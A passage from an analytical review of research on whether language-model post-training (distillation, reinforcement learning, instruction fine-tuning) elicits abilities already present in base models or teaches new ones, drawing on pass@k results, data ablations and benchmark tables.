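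The researchers compared each base model with two post-trained versions, one they made themselves and one released by the model's developer. They made theirs by distillation, training the model on a stronger model's output, in this case mainly worked solutions. The developer of the two Qwen3 models had also used distillation, first on fixed solutions and then by having a larger model guide the small one through its own attempts. The developer of DeepSeek-Math 7B had used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The single-try scores use the original wording.

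| Model | Problems | Base, 1 try | Base, 224 tries | Li and colleagues' distillation, 224 tries | Developer's release, 1 try | Developer's release, 224 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | AMC | 22.4 | 100 | 98 | 87.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | AMC | 27.7 | 98 | 100 | 88.2 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | AMC | 2.8 | 90 | 98 | 22.8 | 95 |
| Qwen3 4B | AIME | 2.5 | 47 | 77 | 55.6 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B | AIME | 2.9 | 55 | 83 | 57.2 | 90 |
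| DeepSeek-Math 7B | AIME | 0.0 | 15 | 45 | 1.0 | 37 |

On AMC, which may have been in the models' training data, the base models solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, so post-training mainly makes success more frequent. On AIME, by contrast, the Qwen3 4B assistant solves more problems in one attempt than its base model does in 224, which is hard to explain by greater reliability alone.

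Distillation is a likely source of new ability, because a stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the base model would almost never produce. Yue and colleagues found evidence of this in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, whose pass@k curve was well above the base model's throughout. This explanation also fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering closed much less of the gap when the tuned model had learned from another model's reasoning.

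The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. DeepSeek-Math's ceiling on AIME rose from 15% to 37%, but supervised fine-tuning came first and could explain the whole rise. Li and colleagues reached 45% with distillation alone, although the difference from 37% could be due to chance.

Some of the measured expansion may be an artefact of the test. The grader looks for a final answer in a particular format, which base models may not always use, though their near-perfect AMC scores suggest this is a minor problem. The Qwen3 4B base model also did better in Spanish than in English on the full set of 100 problems, with 15.0% of its tries correct compared with 9.6%. It is unlikely to know more mathematics in Spanish, so the English prompt probably failed to bring out some of its ability.

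The base models hadn't clearly reached their limits either, because Qwen3 4B's score was still rising, from 43% at 144 tries to 47% at 224. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the same base model solved 64% of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems within 256 tries. The two problem sets only partly overlap, but the difference suggests that 47% is not a firm upper limit.

Longer reinforcement learning might raise the ceiling by itself. *ProRL* (2025) claims in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries" in language models, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the works in an unsettled debate. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite trend in their longest run, where pass@256 fell throughout, but 450 steps on 2,000 problems is a small amount of training. They leave open whether a much larger run could overtake the base model.

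### When reinforcement learning has something to reward

These results may conflict because the models differed before reinforcement learning. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that what reinforcement learning can add depends on how often the model already produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of tries, and on whether it can already carry out each step separately.

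If repeated sampling from a base model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them common. A model that can do every step but never combines them may get no rewards, so it would first need examples that combine the steps. If it can't do one of the steps, it probably needs new training data.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying both to 52718 gives 27185 and then 57185. Qu taught three small models each operation separately, until they carried out both almost perfectly. Some versions were also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. All versions then received the same reinforcement learning on problems with two to four operations. The table gives scores on 150 new problems, before and after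 reinforcement learning.

| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0.0 → 47.6 | 0.0 → 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 100 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 300 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 98.7 → 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
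| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 300 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

Without combined examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning, even though they knew both operations. Gemma did learn. Its training logs show that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. It had failed all 9,600 attempts at the new problems before training, so a zero in a pass@k test doesn't prove that a model can't learn a skill through reinforcement learning.

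Whenever reinforcement learning raised pass@1, it also raised pass@64, in some cases by more than 40 points. So it can let a model solve more problems within a fixed number of tries, at least when complete solutions are rare at the start. This is probably because a model rewarded for a few successes learns something general that it can use on problems it had never solved.

Qu's second property is harder to measure. Some models learned the digit-adding operation only from 300 combined examples. They failed almost every test of it in isolation but used it correctly in some longer solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that testing steps separately has not yet been shown to predict more than complete solutions do. The models were very small, and the task is much simpler than real mathematics.

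### Whether one success in a thousand counts

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behaviours into the set. These definitions would settle many of these cases. The definition of accessible support needs the word "practically" because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sequence of tokens, including a correct proof of any provable theorem.

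The definition doesn't depend on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning can create a capability if its examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit one. Li and Liu consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for an answer y to a prompt x is

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(R ÷ β),

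where p is the base model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer that was 10,000 times rarer than a common mistake becomes about twice as likely as the mistake. A dramatic rise in pass@1 can therefore come entirely from reweighting answers that the base model already had.

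Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to estimate accessible support. Pass@k is the obvious approximation, but its result depends on k. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 23% chance of solving it within 256 tries and a 64% chance within 1,024, so the same ability can fall outside accessible support in one study and inside it in another. The result also depends on the prompt, since two opening tokens can nearly double a base model's accuracy. A measurement of accessible support is therefore meaningful only together with the prompt, the sampling method, the number of tries and the way of checking answers.

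Whether a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has an ability depends on the purpose of the claim. A user with reliable tests and cheap computing can generate a thousand programs and keep the one that works, so the ability is real for that user, but someone who asks for only one answer will almost never see it.

If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and its reasoning is valid, that is strong evidence that it learned how to do so in pretraining. Picking one attempt out of a thousand supplies only about ten bits of information, far too little to specify a long solution, so nearly all of the solution must have come from the model. But on AIME, random guessing also succeeds once in a thousand tries, so only the written reasoning can show whether the model can sometimes solve the problem or just guessed the answer.

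## A thousand style examples against a thousand mathematics examples

If later training mainly sets a model's style, as the superficial alignment hypothesis claims, training on 1,000 good chat answers should bring out a base model's mathematical ability about as well as training on 1,000 solved problems. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this. The solved problems worked far better, and the paper concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But the base model scores higher when given an ordinary prompt with worked examples than after training on either set, so the result is weak evidence that the training added any mathematical ability.

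### Two training sets of the same size

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the Llama 3 8B base model. They trained one on the 1,000 prompts and answers that Zhou and colleagues had collected for *LIMA*, and the other on 1,000 GSM8K training problems with solutions that split each problem into smaller questions and answer them in turn. They repeated the comparison with two-step factual questions, such as what government post the star of a certain film held. GPT-4o, using the prompt from the LIMA study, then judged which model's answer was better.

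| Test | Accuracy, chat examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers chat-tuned model | Judge prefers task-tuned model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 | 14.2 |
| Two-step questions | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 | 23 |

On GSM8K, the judge preferred the chat-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time, although only 14.7% of them were correct. The mathematics-tuned model was right on 46.5% of the problems, so the judge must have rejected its correct answer on at least 30.9% of them. Even if all of the chat-tuned model's correct answers were on those problems, the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of all problems.

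The likely reason is presentation. The mathematics-tuned model writes a terse chain of small questions that ends in a bare number, while the chat-tuned model writes the explanation a reader would expect from an assistant. The judge doesn't always favour chat style, since it preferred the task-tuned model on the two-step questions. But the mathematics result confirms that preference ratings like LIMA's are weak evidence of accuracy.

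Some of the difference in accuracy could also come from format. GSM8K's solutions put a row of hash signs before the final answer, and a strict grader looks for that marker. Only the mathematics-tuned model was trained to write it. Raghavendra and colleagues don't say how strict their grader was, so the chat-tuned model may have solved more than 14.7% of the problems.

### How scores rise with more examples

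The researchers also fine-tuned base models on training sets of different sizes, up to 7,500 examples for mathematics and 10,000 for coding. They tested coding on HumanEval+. Scores followed a power law,

P = a × D^(1/b),

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger b means a flatter curve.

For Llama 3 8B, b is 7.66 in mathematics and 23.43 in coding. A tenfold increase in examples therefore multiplies the mathematics score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35, but the coding score by only about 1.10. On the fitted curves, mathematics rises from 36% with 100 examples to 62% with 7,500, and coding rises from 33% with 100 to 40% with 10,000. The coding result is much closer to what the hypothesis predicts, since the model reaches most of its final score with the first hundred examples. Llama 2 7B, a weaker model,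 improved more in relative terms in coding, from about 8% to 14%.

Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to predict that a few examples should be enough to reach a model's best performance, so they treat the steady rise as evidence against it. The rise does count against that prediction, but it doesn't show that the extra examples taught the model anything new, because practice can also make an existing skill more reliable. The law also can't hold indefinitely, since the mathematics curve for Llama 3 8B would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

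### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what improved, the researchers collected the wrong answers Llama 3 8B gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and all 7,500 mathematics examples. GPT-4o checked each answer for format, arithmetic and reasoning errors, and one answer could have all three. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while arithmetic and reasoning errors kept falling. Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern.

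This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed more than the layout of the answers. The correlations add little to it. Across the versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, the total number of mistakes correlated slightly better with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with format errors (0.93), but four versions are too few for that difference to mean much. A wrong answer also nearly always contains a reasoning or arithmetic error, so counts of those errors would track the total anyway.

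A fall in reasoning errors can also come from better elicitation. Wang and colleagues nearly doubled Olmo 3 7B's GSM8K score with two fixed opening tokens and no training. Many of the answers they corrected, such as solutions that stopped after the first step, would probably have counted as reasoning errors. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this explanation when they write that models can improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively" during post-training.

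Another of their experiments suggests that the test settings understated the base model's ability. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended, and included a description of the event in the prompt. The description contained the answers to the simpler questions, but the base model got only 49% of these right, compared with 86% for a version fine-tuned on two-step questions. An 8-billion-parameter model can surely copy a singer's name out of a sentence, so most of the wrong answers were probably due to how the base model replied.

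Raghavendra and colleagues left worked examples out of the prompts in all of these tests, including the base model's, to measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. That is a reasonable way to compare fine-tuned models with each other, but distinguishing a latent capability from an acquired one would also require testing the base model with worked examples.

### The same base model with a prompt

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* provides a close substitute. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.2% (±2.7 points) on GSM8K, and 60.0% on a smaller sample with 16 examples in the prompt. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) repeats Meta's score for the largest Llama base model and describes it as coming from a prompt with worked examples, so the 57.2% very likely does too.

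Llama 3.1 is slightly later than the model that Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 55.3% for the earlier Llama 3 8B. The lowest of the published figures is 50.8%, for Llama 3.1 8B, in *Learnware of Language Models* (2025). All are higher than the 46.5% that Raghavendra and colleagues report for their model after training on 1,000 mathematics problems.

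The 46.5% therefore doesn't show an acquired capability, since the base model does better with just a few examples in its prompt, which change none of its weights. The 14.7% suggests that training on general chat left most of the model's arithmetic unused, or even suppressed it. The developer's own assistant scores 79.6% in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). The 1,000 mathematics examples close about 49% of the gap between the chat-tuned model and that assistant, and the prompt closes about 63%.

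These shares are rough because the test settings differ. The fine-tuned models generated answers with some random sampling and a repetition penalty of 1.1, and such penalties can damage arithmetic. Under better settings, the mathematics-tuned model might match or pass the prompted base model. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation for the prompted base model's high score. Meta found that 41% of GSM8K's test problems overlapped with its training text, but estimated that the overlap added nothing to the 8-billion-parameter model's score.

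The evidence for learning is stronger with larger training sets. The table compares the fitted curves for four base models with the models' prompted scores. The prompted score for Llama 3 8B is the 55.3% given above, and the other three come from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

| Base model | 1,000 problems (fitted) | 7,500 problems (fitted) | Prompt only | Lead of 7,500 problems over prompt |
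|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 27 | 36 | 23.6 | 13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 61 | 82 | 55.2 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 62 | 55.3 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69 | 86 | 81.7 | 4 |

Fine-tuning on the full set beats the prompt in all four models, but by much more in the two Llama 2 models. Llama 3 8B would need about 3,000 problems to match its prompted score. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, so Llama 3 had probably already learned much of what it could learn from GSM8K's training problems. The margins are approximate because the researchers made only a few training runs with the 70-billion-parameter models and didn't search for the best prompt.

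In a related experiment, Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training problems to the last part of pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Training on typical problems seems to help less when the base model is already strong. Meta left these problems out of that stage for the released models.

None of this fully explains the lead of Meta's assistants. Each cell in the next table lists the base model's score, then the assistant's.

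| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.2 / 84.5 | 83.7 / 95.1 | 89.0 / 96.8 |
| MATH | 20.3 / 51.9 | 41.4 / 68.0 | 53.8 / 73.8 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 / 72.6 | 58.5 / 80.5 | 61.0 / 89.0 |

The GSM8K gap shrinks from 27 points in the smallest model to 8 in the largest. On HumanEval, the largest model still has a 28-point gap, even though completing a function is a natural task for a base model. These gaps are more likely than the 46.5% to reflect an acquired capability. They could still mostly reflect greater reliability, because the scores don't show how many problems the base models would solve with repeated attempts.

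### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that Raghavendra and colleagues tested only one interpretation of the hypothesis. A model can have most of an ability already and still need a great deal of extra information to reach its highest possible score. They therefore tie the hypothesis to a target score. The task complexity, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it has access to the model's weights:

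C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ },

where T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a program. In this form, the hypothesis claims that there are many tasks for which only a very long program would work without the model, but a short one is enough with it.

To find short programs, the researchers tried prompts, training examples with instructions to fine-tune the model on them, and small sets of extra weights. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length. The model also compresses any text in the program, so a solution that the model predicts well adds very few bits.

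The 4,358-bit program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K is probably a prompt, since prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths. If so, the script takes up 3,704 bits, and the prompt's text adds only about 650 bits, or about 80 bytes. The worked examples add so few bits because the model could already predict most of their text. This predictability is stronger evidence of latent ability than the small number of examples alone.

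Beyond that point, more information helps little. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single image file, brought the same model to 78.4%, a gain of another six points for 275 times as much information. Even larger programs barely improved on that. Raghavendra and colleagues found a power law with a similar shape, in which gains are fast at first and then slow, so the two sets of measurements agree more closely than the two conclusions do.

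It's hard to see what single result could refute the hypothesis under the new definition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. They also can't measure how long the program would have to be without the model. Their measurements are still useful, whether or not one calls the adaptation superficial.

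Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar reply to a study by Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned only a model's output layer, got poor results on GSM8K, and concluded that reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge. For Olmo 3 7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found other programs that were both shorter and more accurate, so a model can have an ability that one particular kind of adjustment fails to bring out.

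### What post-training changes in bits

The same method can compare a model before and after post-training. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. Afterwards, programs longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference to its score, so a short prompt was enough to get the model's best performance.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training surfacing knowledge from pretraining. The drop in program length is consistent with that, but it would also occur if post-training had taught the model new mathematics, because a short prompt can elicit an ability in the weights whether it came from pretraining or post-training. The scores the model can reach before post-training are more informative. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after.

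The GSM8K training problems in the post-training data could account for part of that 24-point rise. The "before" versions also come from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before any mid-training. SmolLM3 had another 3.2 trillion tokens of base training before its post-training, which used only 37.5 billion unique tokens. Some or most of the rise may therefore come from further base training.

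Before mid-training, Olmo 3 7B scored at most 67.6% with the methods that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried, which included fine-tuning on a large set of GSM8K-style problems. After mid-training, Wang and colleagues got 85.9% from the base model with two fixed tokens. The test settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but the much weaker intervention scored 18 points higher, which suggests that mid-training added a good deal of usable mathematics.

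The bit counts can also be far too high. SmolLM3 reached its 58.4% only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model. That program stores a complete set of fine-tuned weights. In principle, a program more than 1,000 times shorter could produce the same weights by storing the compressed training data, about 30 million bits, and repeating the fine-tuning.

### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

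If fine-tuning on a tiny training set produces a large gain, the model probably already had most of the ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 29 reasoning traces written by DeepSeek R1 produced a large gain in reasoning performance. The same traces brought small gains or made performance worse in the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

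The smaller models became better at predicting similar traces they had not seen, but this didn't help them solve problems. Like the chat-tuned Llama model, they learned the form of good answers without the accuracy. The traces came from a much stronger model, so they could in principle have taught new methods. But if they contained everything needed, the smaller models should have benefited more.

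Larger models probably don't improve more on the same data just because they have more weights to adjust. To test this, the researchers trained a very small add-on to the 32-billion-parameter model, with 0.03% as many trainable weights, and performance still improved a great deal.

However, these were all instruct models, so the result can't show that the ability came from pretraining. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, their developer had already fine-tuned them on more than a million examples, including worked mathematics, and then applied reinforcement learning. The 29 traces may have elicited an ability that this earlier post-training had added or strengthened.

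*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from pretrained models. The researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits. The researchers compared against their own fine-tuned model rather than a developer's assistant, so full fine-tuning may itself have done little more than elicit capabilities the pretrained model already had.

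Success with a small training set or few trained weights is only indirect evidence of elicitation. *Bits That Count* (2026) instead measures how much generally useful information a model takes in during fine-tuning, a quantity called excess description length. A companion paper, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), develops the theory. In controlled experiments, models that had to learn the relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude more information to reach a given performance than models that already had it, which sometimes needed only a single example.

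This measure may test the Llama 3 results better than accuracy alone. If the first 100 GSM8K problems elicit an ability and the next 7,400 teach one, the measure should differ between the two parts of the training. The power law can't separate them because it fits both with one smooth curve.

### Lambert's account of elicitation

Nathan Lambert, first author of *Tülu 3*, accepts that most of the ability comes from the base model but rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours already in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine, then often improves the car more through months of work on aerodynamics and other systems than it did by changing the chassis. His example is OLMoE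 Instruct, a small open assistant whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 through changes that left most of its pretraining untouched.

Lambert thinks the LIMA study was partly right, but for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He also objects to the word "superficial". A base model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of thought, and its scores then rise across many reasoning tests. He thinks a change that large isn't a matter of style, even if the base model already contained the behaviour.

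The main argument against Lambert's account is that developers teach specific skills with very large training sets. He cites OpenMathInstruct-2, where scores kept rising as the training set grew to 14.3 million examples. He answers that most of the gain came early, and that about a million prompts are usually enough for excellent results at the instruction stage. The curves from Raghavendra and colleagues have the same shape. However, a large early gain from elicitation does not rule out slower learning afterwards, and Lambert grants that their study shows post-training can teach new skills. He adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, so it is often safer to assume the model was exposed to it in pretraining.

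Lambert's best evidence is the efficiency of reinforcement learning. He says that training on a few thousand problems can take a model well past what millions of worked solutions achieved on MATH. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so the methods for solving the problems must come from the model itself. But the number of problems understates the amount of training, because the model tries each one many times. Lambert also doesn't compare the two kinds of training on the same base model, and part of the difference may come from newer base models having seen more mathematics.

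His definition of post-training is also broader than usual, covering everything after the bulk of pretraining, including mid-training. This makes the elicitation account harder to defend, since mid-training can involve trillions of tokens and may teach the model new mathematics. The account is more convincing for a short run of reinforcement learning or for 29 reasoning traces.

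## Removing mathematics, code and worked reasoning from instruction data

Developers fine-tune released assistants on hundreds of thousands or even millions of examples, many of them mathematics or coding problems. To find out what one kind of example contributes, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove that kind, retrain the model and see which scores fall. These experiments clearly show that mathematics examples raise mathematics scores. An ablation alone can't show whether the examples taught the model a skill or brought out one it already had, because the score would rise either way.

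### What developers put into the data

AI2 publishes its fine-tuning data in full. The table gives the share of mathematics and code examples for Tülu 3 and for the two kinds of Olmo 3 assistant. Science problems don't count as mathematics here.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Mathematics | Code | Examples with long reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | 36% | 15% | None |
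| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | 13% | 15% | None |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 38% | 30% | Nearly all |

General chat makes up about 12% of Tülu 3's examples, a third of the share for mathematics. Olmo 3 Instruct has less mathematics, but another 22% of its examples are logic puzzles and other reasoning problems.

*SmolLM3* (2025), by Hugging Face, which developed the model, reports that 0.8 billion of the 1.8 billion tokens in the model's fine-tuning data (44%) come from examples with reasoning traces.

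Counting examples can understate how much of the training data is worked reasoning. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes an early version of the SmolLM3 data in which one set of 835 long solutions made up about 1% of the examples but 11% of the tokens. Counting examples can also overstate the number of different problems. Olmo 3 Think's largest mathematics set has about 753,000 examples, but it repeats each problem up to 16 times with different solutions, so it probably contains about 47,000 problems.

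### Flan with and without chain of thought

Chung and colleagues at Google introduced the Flan 2022 collection, which has about 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks, and used it to tune the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. Some examples include a chain of thought. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on the full collection and on versions with one component removed, to measure what each component contributed.

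The table shows some of the results. The familiar tasks also appear in the training data, but the 23 difficult tasks in BIG-Bench Hard do not. Each cell gives the score without examples in the test prompt, then the score with them.

| Version | Familiar tasks | Chain-of-thought tasks | BIG-Bench Hard, with written-out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
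| No chain-of-thought data | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| No reversed tasks | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
| No training prompts with examples | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 18.6 / 23.3 |

Without chain-of-thought data, the model lost 7 to 10 points on chain-of-thought tasks and almost nothing on familiar tasks. The large drop on BIG-Bench Hard is not specific to chain-of-thought data, however, because the model did about as badly there without reversed tasks, which ask it to produce the question from the answer.

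The last row is a clear case of a score falling with no loss of knowledge. The model trained without examples in its prompts saw the same tasks in fewer layouts. On familiar tasks, it lost 12.6 points when the test prompt contained examples and only 1.3 when it didn't.

### Tülu 3 with one group of examples removed

Lambert and colleagues ran similar experiments with a much stronger base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The HumanEval scores below are pass@10. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

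| Examples removed | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| Mathematics | 64.1 | 23.5 | 86.0 | 70.6 | 12.0 |
| Persona sets | 76.8 | 30.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 | 13.5 |
| WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 70.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 32.6 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 12.4 |

Removing the mathematics examples lowered GSM8K by 12.1 points and MATH by 8.0, while coding and chat scores hardly changed. Removing WildChat, a set of 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, lowered the chat score by 4.9 points and barely changed the mathematics scores. Chat examples evidently do little to improve mathematics scores, as the comparison of 1,000 chat examples with 1,000 mathematics examples also suggested.

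Without a mathematics set in its fine-tuning data, the model scored 64.1% on GSM8K and 23.5% on MATH. Meta reports 57.2% and 20.3% for the prompted base model. If the test settings are close enough to compare, the mathematics examples account for about two thirds of the improvement over the prompted base model on GSM8K and 70% on MATH. Some of the rest could also come from mathematics, because the remaining data included tasks from Flan, which includes reasoning problems.

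Lambert and colleagues made the persona sets by giving GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asking for a problem to suit each one. These sets supply about 220,000 of the 334,000 mathematics examples. Removing them took away two thirds of the mathematics data but lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points. Lambert and colleagues write that the GSM8K score also dropped, but their table shows a rise of 0.6. The remaining 114,000 mathematics examples were enough for nearly all of the benefit. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports similar redundancy. It combines parts of the Tülu 3 data and another open collection, SmolTalk, into a set 14% smaller than Tülu 3's, with comparable or better results on key tests.

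A benefit that levels off this early fits elicitation well, since a model needs fewer examples to start using a skill it already has than to learn a new one. The benefit would also level off early if the persona problems repeated what the other sets already taught.

The 19-point drop on IFEval shows that instruction data can have a large effect on a score without teaching the model a new ability. Most of the drop probably comes from losing the persona sets' examples of precise instructions, which number about 30,000 and make up only 3% of all the data. GPT-4o wrote them to cover the 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. Llama 3.1 8B could surely write three paragraphs before it saw these examples, but they probably made it treat constraints such as a paragraph count as binding.

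None of these versions leaves out all of the code. The persona sets include 35,000 Python problems, and the HumanEval score fell by 1.7 points without them. It fell by the same amount without the safety examples, which have nothing to do with programming. A difference of 1.7 points is about three of HumanEval's 164 problems, so it could easily be chance. The drop in mathematics is much too large to be chance. Five training runs with different random seeds gave average scores between 59.8 and 60.1 across all tests.

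Removing examples also shortens training. Without the mathematics sets, the model trained on about 605,000 examples instead of 939,000. Lambert and colleagues found that GSM8K scores improved with the amount of data even when the proportions stayed the same, so part of the 12.1-point drop may come from training on less data overall. A cleaner ablation would replace the missing examples with other examples.

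Another possible cause is leaked test problems. Lambert and colleagues compared all their prompts with the test questions and removed 11.3% of one mathematics set because it overlapped with MATH. They report that average scores fell slightly after rounds of this cleaning, so overlap can raise a score without adding or eliciting any skill.

On MATH, the choice of base model mattered more than the mathematics examples. On GSM8K, it mattered more only when the new base model was much larger. Lambert and colleagues trained four base models on the same data:

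| Base model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 86.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 53.7 |

Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a slightly smaller model with far more mathematics in its base training, raised the MATH score by 24.9 points. That is about three times the gain from the mathematics examples in Llama 3.1 8B's instruction data.

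### Adding one ingredient at a time

When Ettinger and colleagues designed the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, they added data rather than removing it. They started with 100,000 mixed examples, added one kind of data at a time and tuned the older OLMo 2 on each version.

| Data | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mix | 30.1 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
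| With mathematics | 39.7 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| With code | 28.2 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| With precise instructions | 42.2 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| With WildChat | 32.2 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 |

Examples of precise instructions raised GSM8K scores by 12.1 points, more than mathematics examples did. Many of them were prompts from across Tülu 3 with added constraints, so some were probably mathematics problems. On the harder MATH test, however, they added only 1.3 points, compared with 7.6 for mathematics examples. This suggests that the model could already solve many of the GSM8K problems it got wrong, but needed to answer more carefully or in a form that the grader accepted. Harder problems seem to require mathematics examples.

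Adding data can also lower scores. Mathematics data lowered OLMo 2's scores on both HumanEval and IFEval, and precise-instruction data cut its HumanEval score from 23.2% to 14.6%. Neither set is likely to have removed OLMo 2's ability to program. A small shift in the kind of answer a model gives can probably lower scores this much. If so, gains of the same size could have an equally shallow cause.

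### Code examples and other kinds of reasoning

In *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether code examples help with problems outside programming. They used ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users posted online. After removing the mathematics conversations, they made three training sets of about 10,000 examples each, with 0%, 50% or 100% code. Because the sets are equal in size, they avoid the main weakness of the Tülu 3 ablations.

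They tuned base models from six families on each set and tested them on 12 tasks, with no examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy.

| Base model | No code | Half code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
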